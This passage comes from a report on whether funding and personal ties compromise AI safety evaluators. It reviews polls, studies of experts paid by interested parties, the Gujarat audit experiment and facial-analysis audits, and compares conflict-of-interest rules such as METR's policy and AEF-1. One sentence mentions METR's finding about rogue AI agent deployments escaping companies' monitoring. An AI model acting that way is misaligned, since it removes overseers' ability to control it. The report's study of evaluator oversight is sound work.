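Those answers make it unclear what people meant by "independently". A respondent who thinks the government favours the companies may want a regulator independent of both. An evaluator that takes no company money but relies on ministers for its budget would be independent only of the companies.

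People also differ in how much weight they give independence. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence* reports that 58% of respondents in an earlier UK survey thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely. Adults aged 18 to 44 leaned towards oversight by companies, while those 55 and over favoured the government or an independent body. The survey had 3,513 respondents, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), which is enough to detect a real difference between age groups.

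### What "independent experts" leaves open

The 72% who told Gallup that independent experts should test AI were not necessarily endorsing METR. That wording assumes the testers are independent and expert, which are the two things people usually dispute. The White House officials who considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies could have given the same answer as the groups' defenders, and so could someone who would rather have the programmer John Carmack do the work. The result is compatible with wide trust in METR, with almost none, and with most people having no opinion of it.

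Naming the evaluator in the question would help only with respondents who had heard of it. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that 68% of 3,152 American adults called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in June 2026, up from 60% a year earlier. But people can learn a lot about chatbots without learning who tests them. Someone who first sees the name METR in a questionnaire can react only to the pollster's description. The pollster could accurately call it "a nonprofit that takes no funding from the leading developers" or "a nonprofit that relies on the leading developers for access", and respondents would probably answer differently depending on which description they read.

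Poll respondents also choose a tester without knowing whether the tester will report that a popular model is safe or that the government should block it. This omission matters because experimental evidence suggests that people don't judge evaluators purely on their independence and skill.

### What happens when the funder changes

The cleanest experiment on funding comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American internists short summaries of clinical trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The summaries randomly varied in whether they described methods of high, medium or low rigour, and in whether they disclosed funding from a pharmaceutical company, disclosed funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or did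 not mention funding. The physicians rated each trial's rigour, their confidence in the result and their willingness to prescribe the drug.

Company funding lowered all three ratings. Compared with a summary that did not mention funding, it reduced the odds of a higher rating by 37% for rigour, 29% for confidence and 32% for willingness to prescribe. Compared with NIH funding, it reduced the odds of greater willingness to prescribe by 48%. If half of the physicians would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, an effect of that size would mean that about 34% would prescribe it after an identical company-funded trial.

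The effect on perceived rigour is the most telling, because the described methods were the same. Physicians' suspicion about money also affected how they judged the science, as Cash and colleagues had observed in environmental disputes. A physician might reasonably trust a company's result less but still rate its trial design highly.

The physicians also responded to rigour. High rigour, compared with medium, multiplied the odds of greater willingness to prescribe by 3.07, and company funding reduced willingness about equally at every level of rigour. Multiplying the two effects suggests that the odds would be about 1.6 times as high for a highly rigorous company-funded trial as for a moderately rigorous NIH-funded one. By analogy, an evaluator that takes a developer's money could offset the loss of credibility by doing much better work, if its readers can recognise that the work is better.

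That condition is hard for AI evaluations to meet. Internists are trained to read trials, and the summaries gave them the information they needed to judge each one. Most readers of an AI evaluation have neither the training nor the information, so taking a developer's money could reduce trust in the findings more among the public than it did among these physicians. The experiment can't confirm this because it included only physicians.

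### Who counts as an expert

The physicians reacted to money, but *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2011) showed that people also react to a scientist's conclusion. The researchers asked about 1,500 American adults to imagine a friend who was undecided about a disputed risk and planned to read a scientist's book on it. The fictional scientists all had impressive credentials, including a doctorate from one leading university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied only whether the scientist said the risk was high or low. The topics were climate change, nuclear waste disposal and laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

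The researchers had measured participants' values beforehand. "Hierarchical individualists" respect authority and dislike restrictions on business, while "egalitarian communitarians" distrust inequality and favour collective solutions. When the scientist said that climate change was a serious danger, 88% of the egalitarian communitarians but only 23% of the hierarchical individualists agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. When the same scientist played down the danger, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept his expertise.

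This makes the polls harder to interpret. Both groups could sincerely tell a pollster that independent experts should assess climate risk and still disagree about who counts as an expert, because each would judge that partly by the person's conclusions. In a survey that accompanied the experiment, people of each outlook tended to think that most scientists agreed with their own side.

Kahan and his co-authors attribute the pattern to motivated reasoning, in which people protect beliefs that tie them to their group. Under Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, it would instead reflect reasonable doubt about a surprising source. The experiment cannot easily distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, listing an evaluation team's qualifications will do little to persuade readers who already believe the opposite of its findings.

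AI risk divided Americans much less sharply in 2026. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI systems and that Congress should address it. The wording encouraged agreement, but it did so for both parties. AP-NORC's September poll found a larger split over pace, though majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said that AI was developing too quickly. As long as attitudes to AI remain only loosely tied to party or values, the effect that Kahan and his co-authors measured should be weaker for findings of danger from AI. But climate change was not always partisan either, and evaluators can't assume that attitudes to AI will stay this way.

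### When disclosure backfires

An obvious remedy for a suspected conflict of interest is to disclose it and let the audience decide. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this by having students guess how much money was in jars of coins. One student, the estimator, saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for an accurate guess. Another, the adviser, examined the jar closely and sent the estimator a suggested value.

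Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, so their interests matched the estimator's. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the pairs with this conflict of interest, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about their incentive and about $24 when they did. Estimators who learned of the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had raised it. Their guesses were higher and less accurate than without disclosure, and the advisers earned more.

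Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects to be discounted may exaggerate to compensate, as in Crawford and Sobel's model of strategic advice. An adviser may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been fairly warned. The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model corrects for the exaggeration accurately, but the students did not. Real audiences seem to know to discount a conflicted source, but not by how much.

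It is uncertain how far this applies to AI evaluators. An evaluator has a reputation to protect, and its rivals read what it publishes, while the students gave anonymous advice about jars and could expect no consequences. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) also gives a reason to keep disclosure. Advisers in that study could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. This deterrent effect may be the main benefit of disclosure in AI evaluation too. A rule that makes evaluators publish their income from developers could lead them to refuse the money, even if readers would not have known how to adjust for it.

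### Labels that certify an AI system

Two studies of certification labels come closer to AI. Such a label means that somebody has examined a system and found it acceptable, and most people would encounter an evaluator's work in roughly this form, if at all.

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302. The survey described low-stakes and high-stakes uses of AI. A label significantly increased people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees said a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but could less easily address doubts about the model's performance. Dangerous-capability tests concern what a model can do, so their findings may be closer to claims about performance, which labels support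 poorly.

In a preregistered online experiment, *In Seal We Trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that a seal had no general effect on how much people trusted an AI system, but did increase trust among participants who trusted the institution that issued it. This second result doesn't prove that a more trusted issuer would have increased trust in the system, because people who trust institutions may also respond better to anything that looks official. Still, one would expect this pattern if people judge a system partly by the reputation of the seal's issuer, and that would explain why an unknown evaluator's approval changes few minds.

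The two studies used different labels and different situations, and either could explain why their results differed. Both also measured reactions to good news, since a company chooses to display a label because it helps sell the product. They did not test reactions to alarming findings, such as a report that a model can help someone attack a power grid.

### Stated trust against measured reactions

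Polls and experiments both suggest that people are wary of company involvement in testing. Only 37% of Gallup's respondents wanted each company to test its own systems, and physicians gave a trial lower ratings when a company had paid for it. The experiment also showed that company funding reduces confidence in a trial without eliminating it, which a poll asking people to choose between testers could not have shown. A developer's payment would therefore probably make an evaluator's reassuring report less convincing, at least to technically trained readers. The size of the effect is a guess, because drug companies have a long public history of slanting research, while AI developers' dealings with evaluators are new.

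The surveys and experiments are harder to reconcile on independence. Poll respondents favour independent experts by large margins, as if an evaluator's independence were fixed. In Kahan and his co-authors' experiment, participants were more or less willing to accept the same man, with the same credentials, as an expert depending on his conclusion. An evaluator that gains a sceptical audience's trust by cutting its ties to developers might therefore lose that trust with its next finding.

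The 89% in Verasight's poll who wanted companies to disclose their safety tests were asking for results, which competent outsiders can check once they are published. Disclosing who paid for a test may not help readers in the same way, since students in the coin-jar experiment did worse when they learned about their advisers' incentives. A report that includes both may tell readers more about the model without helping them judge the person who tested it.

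Experiments support the prediction from Bayes' theorem that findings against a source's expected bias persuade people most. *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, 1978) found that a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment persuaded students more when they had read background on him that led them to expect him to side with business. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2017) tested corrections of the false claim that Barack Obama's health law would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. The most effective correction came from a Republican, who had a political reason not to deny the rumour.

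Neither experiment was about AI, but audiences for AI evaluations probably react the same way. Gallup's respondents could not show this reaction because they had to choose a tester before there was any finding.

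## Field studies of whether pay sways evaluators and whether companies act on findings

The physicians who trusted company-funded trials less were assuming that the money had affected the research. Testing such an assumption requires comparing paid evaluators' reports with a separate measurement, or giving the same evidence to evaluators who think they work for different people. Researchers have done both in fields other than AI.

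### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The written safeguards look strict. For example, an auditor cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

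Hardly anyone involved believed the reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed most of them as a formality.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system, in which they picked each plant's auditor at random and paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned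 between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending partly on how closely their readings matched these checks. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Late in the second year, the researchers had the colleges check plants in both groups. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. This suggests that auditors were inventing figures that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

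The new system reduced that share to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still reported that 39% of plants were just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the checks.

Under the ordinary system, 56% of the check readings were within the limits. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, we can calculate from these figures that a report of compliance should have raised a reader's confidence that a reading was within the limit from 56% to only 66%. Under the new system, it should have raised that confidence from 62% to 92%. The regulator was therefore right to give the old reports little weight.

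About six months after the last audit visit, the researchers measured pollution themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the ordinary one, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the ordinary system, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate.

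The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. Plants seem to have cut pollution when an honest report would have led to a heavy penalty.

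The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomized its timing.

### Experts who scored the same offenders

An AI evaluator's work is often more like forensic psychology, in which an expert reads a file and judges how dangerous a person is, than like measuring wastewater. In real trials, opposing experts tend to score the same offender in ways that favour the side that hired them. This might happen only because lawyers pick experts who already favour their side.

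In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) studied experts whom lawyers had not chosen. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used measures of risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores.

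The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average prosecution-side score would have been higher than about 80% of defence-side scores. Other differences were smaller, and the researchers concluded only that some of the experts showed the bias.

The experts did not recognize the bias in themselves. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the researchers later sent participants the scores so they could compare themselves with others. Public-sector experts still thought private practitioners were the ones at risk, and older and younger experts blamed each other.

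The experts' scores shifted towards whichever side they thought had hired them, so funders other than developers may also sway evaluators. A donor who fears AI, for example, might sway them in the opposite direction from a developer. But the experiment did not test donors, who may make their wishes less obvious than a prosecutor does.

### Company money in medical research

The medical evidence covers far more studies but isolates the effect of money less well. A 2017 review for the medical-evidence organization Cochrane, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with those funded in other ways. The manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked well and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions, according to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded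 research*.

Some of that gap may arise without bias, since companies have reason to fund trials of products they already expect to succeed. But the reviewers could not explain the gap with standard checks for bias in a study's methods. A sponsor can influence a study in ways those checks may miss, such as by framing the question or choosing which results to publish (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017). So the physicians in the earlier experiment were reasonable to trust a company's trial less, even when its described methods were sound.

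The conclusions of industry-funded studies were also less likely to agree with the studies' own results, although this finding comes from only six papers. The finding suggests that people should read an evaluator's results as well as its summary.

The review found no apparent difference in how the two groups of studies reported harms. AI risk evaluators mostly report on harms, so this is mildly reassuring. It doesn't rule out bias, because a company can also avoid bad news by not looking for it.

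### How bias can arise without intent

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most professionals with a conflict of interest never decide to mislead anyone. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more critically. They are also more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. A financial auditor only has to accept or reject accounts that the client has prepared, and an AI evaluator who reviews a developer's own risk report is in a similar position.

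Small concessions can also grow. Moore and colleagues describe an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year, objecting to something slightly worse would mean admitting an earlier mistake, so the auditor lets that pass too. By the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, and by the fourth the auditor and the client are hiding it together. Moore and colleagues suggest this partly explains why the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. An AI evaluator that assesses each new model from the same developer could come under similar pressure.

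This kind of bias leaves little evidence. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission held hearings on whether accounting firms should sell consulting services to companies they audited. The commissioners looked for a memo or email that would prove corruption, and the industry replied that nobody had shown that consulting had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues compare this demand for proof to asking for proof that smoking caused one particular person's lung cancer. If an auditor is sincere, no incriminating memo will exist. A lack of proof that a tie altered an AI evaluator's conclusion is therefore only weak evidence that it did not.

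The argument relies heavily on laboratory psychology. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that studies of real audits disagree about whether high consulting fees bias auditors. But experiments in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) found that participants' judgements favoured the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said.

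In Gujarat, by contrast, better incentives greatly reduced false reporting, most likely because much of it was deliberate. Auditors who make up readings know they are doing so, and can start measuring when the pay and the checks make honesty worthwhile. But someone who sincerely believes a biased judgement doesn't know it needs correcting.

### Naming companies in public

Unlike the regulator in Gujarat, which could cut off a plant's electricity, an audit of facial-analysis software relied on publicity. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that classify faces as male or female, made by IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. They used the software as any customer could, testing it on photographs of members of parliament chosen to balance sex and skin tone. They sent the companies their results in December 2017, and the results became public, with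 the companies named, in February 2018.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes a second test in August 2018 that added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's error rates on the groups where it did worst and best.

| Company | Named in first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
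| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively, but no lighter-skinned men.

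This suggests that naming companies can get them to act, especially since IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they released their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison can't show whether they were improving more slowly. Buolamwini also had a conflict of interest because she was measuring the effect of her own earlier audit, though counting errors on a fixed set of photographs leaves less room for bias than judging an offender's file.

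Even an error rate depends on which answers the tester counts. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the researchers found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

### Amazon's rejection

Amazon publicly rejected the results in January 2019, when Matt Wood, an executive at its cloud-computing division, AWS, called the research misleading in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Wood said that the research tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as gender, so its results did not apply to facial recognition, which matches faces and which police use to identify people. He added that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold and had used a version of the Rekognition software that Amazon had since improved.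 Wood wrote that Amazon's own test of more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how accurately the software identified gender, but he gave no error rates.

None of these objections concerned the researchers' funding or motives. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the distinction between analysis and recognition in its *Note to Press* (2019). About two dozen AI researchers defended the audit in an open letter that April, according to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition*. They argued that the two technologies are closely related, so bias in one is a reason to worry about the other. The signatories included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon, but also Gebru, who had co-written the first audit.

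Each side also said the other had not responded to it. SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased* reported that Buolamwini said she had sent Amazon preliminary results seven months earlier and received no reply, and that the software had not improved when she retested it a couple of months later. Wood wrote that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate.

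In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial injustice, Amazon announced that it would bar police from using its facial-recognition software for at least a year. Shareholders and politicians had cited the first audit when calling for limits on the technology, so the research may have contributed to the decision, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered more.

### A government test that both sides quoted

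Wood's post had described the tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, as an existing standard. In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 facial-recognition algorithms from 99 developers, according to Good Morning America's *After federal study finds racial bias in facial recognition tech*. The tests used more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people. Amazon did not provide its algorithm, Common Dreams (2019) reported. Wood had said that Rekognition ran on Amazon's servers and could not be downloaded for outside testing.

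NIST found that the accuracy of most face recognition algorithms varied between demographic groups. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell facial recognition technology, thanked NIST and called it a "non-biased" organization, according to SDM Magazine's *SIA Applauds NIST Study on Facial Recognition*. The Security Industry Association (2020) then argued that NIST's results showed the technology working far better across racial groups than people had been told. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) argued similarly, noting that the most accurate identification algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups.

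Bennie Thompson, the Democratic chairman of the House homeland security committee, drew the opposite conclusion, saying that the systems were even more biased than the committee had feared (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Government Facial Recognition Report Confirms Unreliability and Racial Bias*, 2019). The next day he asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether it should stop using them (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Chairman Thompson Writes DHS on Shocking Facial Recognition Report*, 2019). Campaigners renewed their calls for a ban, and one said that facial recognition would be dangerous even if it became more accurate. NIST's lead author, Patrick Grother, said that some of the media had overgeneralized the findings (Biometric Update, *SIA blasts misrepresentation of facial recognition studies*).

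Both sides accepted the data but disagreed about whether the typical algorithm or the best one mattered more. NIST's reputation may have helped, but each side also found something it liked in the report, so their praise doesn't show that either would have accepted a wholly unwelcome result.

### What carries over to AI risk

The Gujarat system worked partly because a checker could return to the same outlet within days and measure the same pollutant. Some AI findings, such as the result of a hacking test, can be checked in a similar way. But METR's conclusion about rogue deployments inside AI companies required judgements about the agents' abilities and motives and the companies' monitoring. Nobody can measure the error in such judgements, which an accuracy bonus would require.

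The Gujarat experiment gives only limited support to proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common pool, because it tested pooled pay together with random assignment and repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues argue that the three depend on one another. An auditor whose work isn't checked can keep a higher fee and still do no work, or secretly take money from the plant. A reputation for leniency also still brings in clients unless auditors are randomly assigned. Random assignment is harder in AI, where few organizations can do the most demanding evaluations, than in Gujarat, where more than 30 audit firms took part each year.

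For findings that nobody can measure again, Murrie and colleagues' experiment is probably the better guide, because their experts were also judging risk from incomplete evidence. Embedded evaluators may be especially prone to favouring the developer, since they work daily with the people whose decisions they assess. Researchers could test whether evaluators are swayed by who commissions a review by giving them identical records of a model's behaviour and telling half that the developer had commissioned it and the rest that a safety charity had.

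Getting a developer to act on a finding may also be harder than it was with facial analysis. Reducing their error rates gave IBM and Microsoft better products to sell. A developer that learns its model can help with a biological attack may have to delay the release or make the model refuse some legitimate requests, and either could drive customers away.

Evaluators can still publish comparisons of rival models after release without permission, as the facial-analysis researchers did. But they can study internal models and confidential safeguards only on the developer's terms. Penalties could give developers another reason to act, as they did for the dirtiest plants in Gujarat, but the White House accord is voluntary.

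## Who pays AI evaluators, and the rules on conflicts of interest

In Gujarat, it was clear that the factories paid the auditors. AI evaluators rely on a mix of donations, government grants, commercial fees and free use of the developers' models, and outsiders have only recently begun to trace where this support comes from.

### Where the money comes from

The broadest study of evaluators' funding, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were developers' tests of their own models. The average card cited about seven evaluations, about two of them by outside organizations. The same few outside organizations kept appearing in different developers' cards, and some had taken money from developers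 whose models they helped to evaluate.

The researchers also found that the money came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and that it was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. They compared the funding with chance because any small field has few funders. For example, if 20 grants fell at random on ten equally likely funders, each funder would make two grants on average, and the chance that any of them made eight or more would be about 0.4%.

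A result above chance is unsurprising, since no one expects donors to pick evaluators at random. But it matters to readers who want several independent opinions. If three evaluators share a funder, any influence the funder has could affect all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The study did not examine whether funding changed any finding. Its sample also depends on which evaluations developers choose to cite in their system cards and on what evaluators and funders choose to disclose.

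METR publishes more about its income on its website than the law requires of a charity. Most of its income comes from donations, and it names many of the donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading developers.

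Some of METR's donors have invested in Anthropic, which METR evaluates. METR has received grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. METR lists its supporters but not their investments.

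METR also accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, which are worth money and which a developer can stop supplying. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the grant lasts, but a provider's credits as only partly under its control. By that standard, METR's cash is more secure than its free tokens.

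Transluce, another of the four evaluators in OpenAI's pilot, has a different rule. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Under METR's rule, Transluce would have had to refuse this money, more than a third of its income. It took nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, though the policy would allow them if Transluce disclosed the payment. The employees don't donate on their company's behalf, but their wealth may depend on its success. Transluce publishes the percentages, so readers can judge how much this matters.

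### What a map of ties can prove

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the connections among AI companies, the twelve organizations in the AI Evaluator Forum, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

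One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have also supported METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".

That comparison is a fair test of how independent the evaluators look. Most people would be suspicious of an oil-industry inspector with a career like Hedley's, and METR itself uses a similar test, described below. The map is much weaker evidence of how the evaluators behave, because it contains no findings. A missing line is also weak evidence that no connection exists, since Bak-Coleman says the map is far from exhaustive. He used AI extensively to help make it and has asked readers to report errors.

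The oil comparison also overlooks that AI donors can have conflicting motives. An oil company shareholder would presumably like a reassuring report about oil. Someone who owns Anthropic shares and gives to METR because they fear AI has a financial reason to welcome a reassuring report and a moral reason to welcome an alarming one. In the worked example from Bayes' theorem, readers could adjust for a suspected bias because they knew its direction. Readers of Bak-Coleman's map learn of a reason for suspicion but can't tell from it which findings to discount.

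Researchers could learn more by comparing evaluators that have many ties to a developer with evaluators that have few, when both have tested the same model for the same risk. They could start with the study of system cards, but it may contain few suitable pairs because the cards have about two outside evaluations each, on many different subjects.

### The rules compared

The field's main attempt at a common standard is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation and comes with a checklist. Besides conflicts of interest, it covers the evaluator's access to the model, computing power, time and freedom to choose methods, as Adan and colleagues explain.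 It also requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.

Bak-Coleman quotes a thought experiment from METR's policy. Staff list every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment and how those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full list. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

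The table compares these two sets of rules with the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, the EU's code of practice, the US rules for auditors of public companies, and the usual practice of medical and scientific journals.

| Rules | Payment | Equity | Recent or pending jobs | Family ties | Competitors' stakes | Funders' holdings | Future access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Developer may not control evaluator's finances | Staff who hold it step aside | Checklist asks about current jobs | Spouse's or dependant's equity counts | Disclose | Not on checklist | Not addressed |
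| METR's policy | No company money; free tokens allowed | Reasonable-person test | Reasonable-person test | Reasonable-person test | No money from any AI company | Test covers staff only | Test covers staff only |
| September letter | None that depends on findings | Developers may not own evaluator | Disclose and mitigate | Disclose and mitigate | Developers may not own evaluator | Disclose and mitigate | No retaliation |
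| EU code | General duty of independence | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty |
| US financial audit | Company pays, but not according to result | Barred for audit team | No auditing of periods worked for company | Spouse's equity barred | Rules concern the audited company | No close equivalent | Company must report dismissing its auditor |
| Journals | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose, often for several years back | Disclose | Often disclose | Name the funder | Not usually asked |

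Suppose an evaluator, Maya, left an AI developer six months ago and sold her shares in it. Her husband is a paid adviser to the developer, and the foundation that funds her current employer owns shares in the developer. Her employer now wants her to help assess the developer's newest model.

Maya would pass AEF-1's question about jobs, because she no longer works for the company. She would not have to step aside over her husband's fee, because it is not equity, but she would if the company had paid him in shares. No item on the checklist covers the foundation's holdings. AEF-1 also imposes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover all three ties if her employer thought them relevant.

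Maya's old job and her husband's work would probably count as conflicts of interest under METR's test, since most people would trust the assessment less if they knew about either. METR could then keep her off the project, limit her role or disclose the ties. The test concerns staff, so METR would not have to ask about the foundation.

Under the September letter, her employer would have to disclose and mitigate her conflicts, but the letter doesn't specify how. The EU code would require her to qualify as independent, a term that has needed some clarification. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the European AI Office has held a workshop on what independence and qualifications to expect of outside evaluators.

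The US audit rules would be the strictest for Maya. An auditor may not help audit any period in which she worked for the company, and the closest equivalent in AI would be a ban on evaluating models she had helped build. She would also be disqualified if her husband oversaw the company's accounts. If he advised the company on something else, the regulator would ask whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt her objectivity. A journal would be the most lenient and would publish her work with a declaration of her interests.

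The audit rules set strict limits on auditors' personal conflicts of interest, but they let the company under audit pay the bill. METR refuses all company money but leaves staff conflicts to judgement. Its test is what an outsider would think of a conflict, which METR's own staff have to guess. The forensic psychologists who favoured the side that hired them did not notice their own bias, and METR's staff may likewise find their colleagues' ties less worrying than a stranger would. An outside panel could apply the same test more convincingly.

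### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman published his map in November 2026, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He replied on 3 December with the second essay, which contains the story of Andy and his sister. He argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes because its authors ignored decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields. He notes that nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, and that it runs to about 19 pages, while the policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page long.

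His most persuasive complaint is that the checklist asks only about current jobs. It asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last week, finished consulting for it yesterday or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Conflict-of-interest policies elsewhere almost always cover some past period. The journal *PNAS*, for example, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

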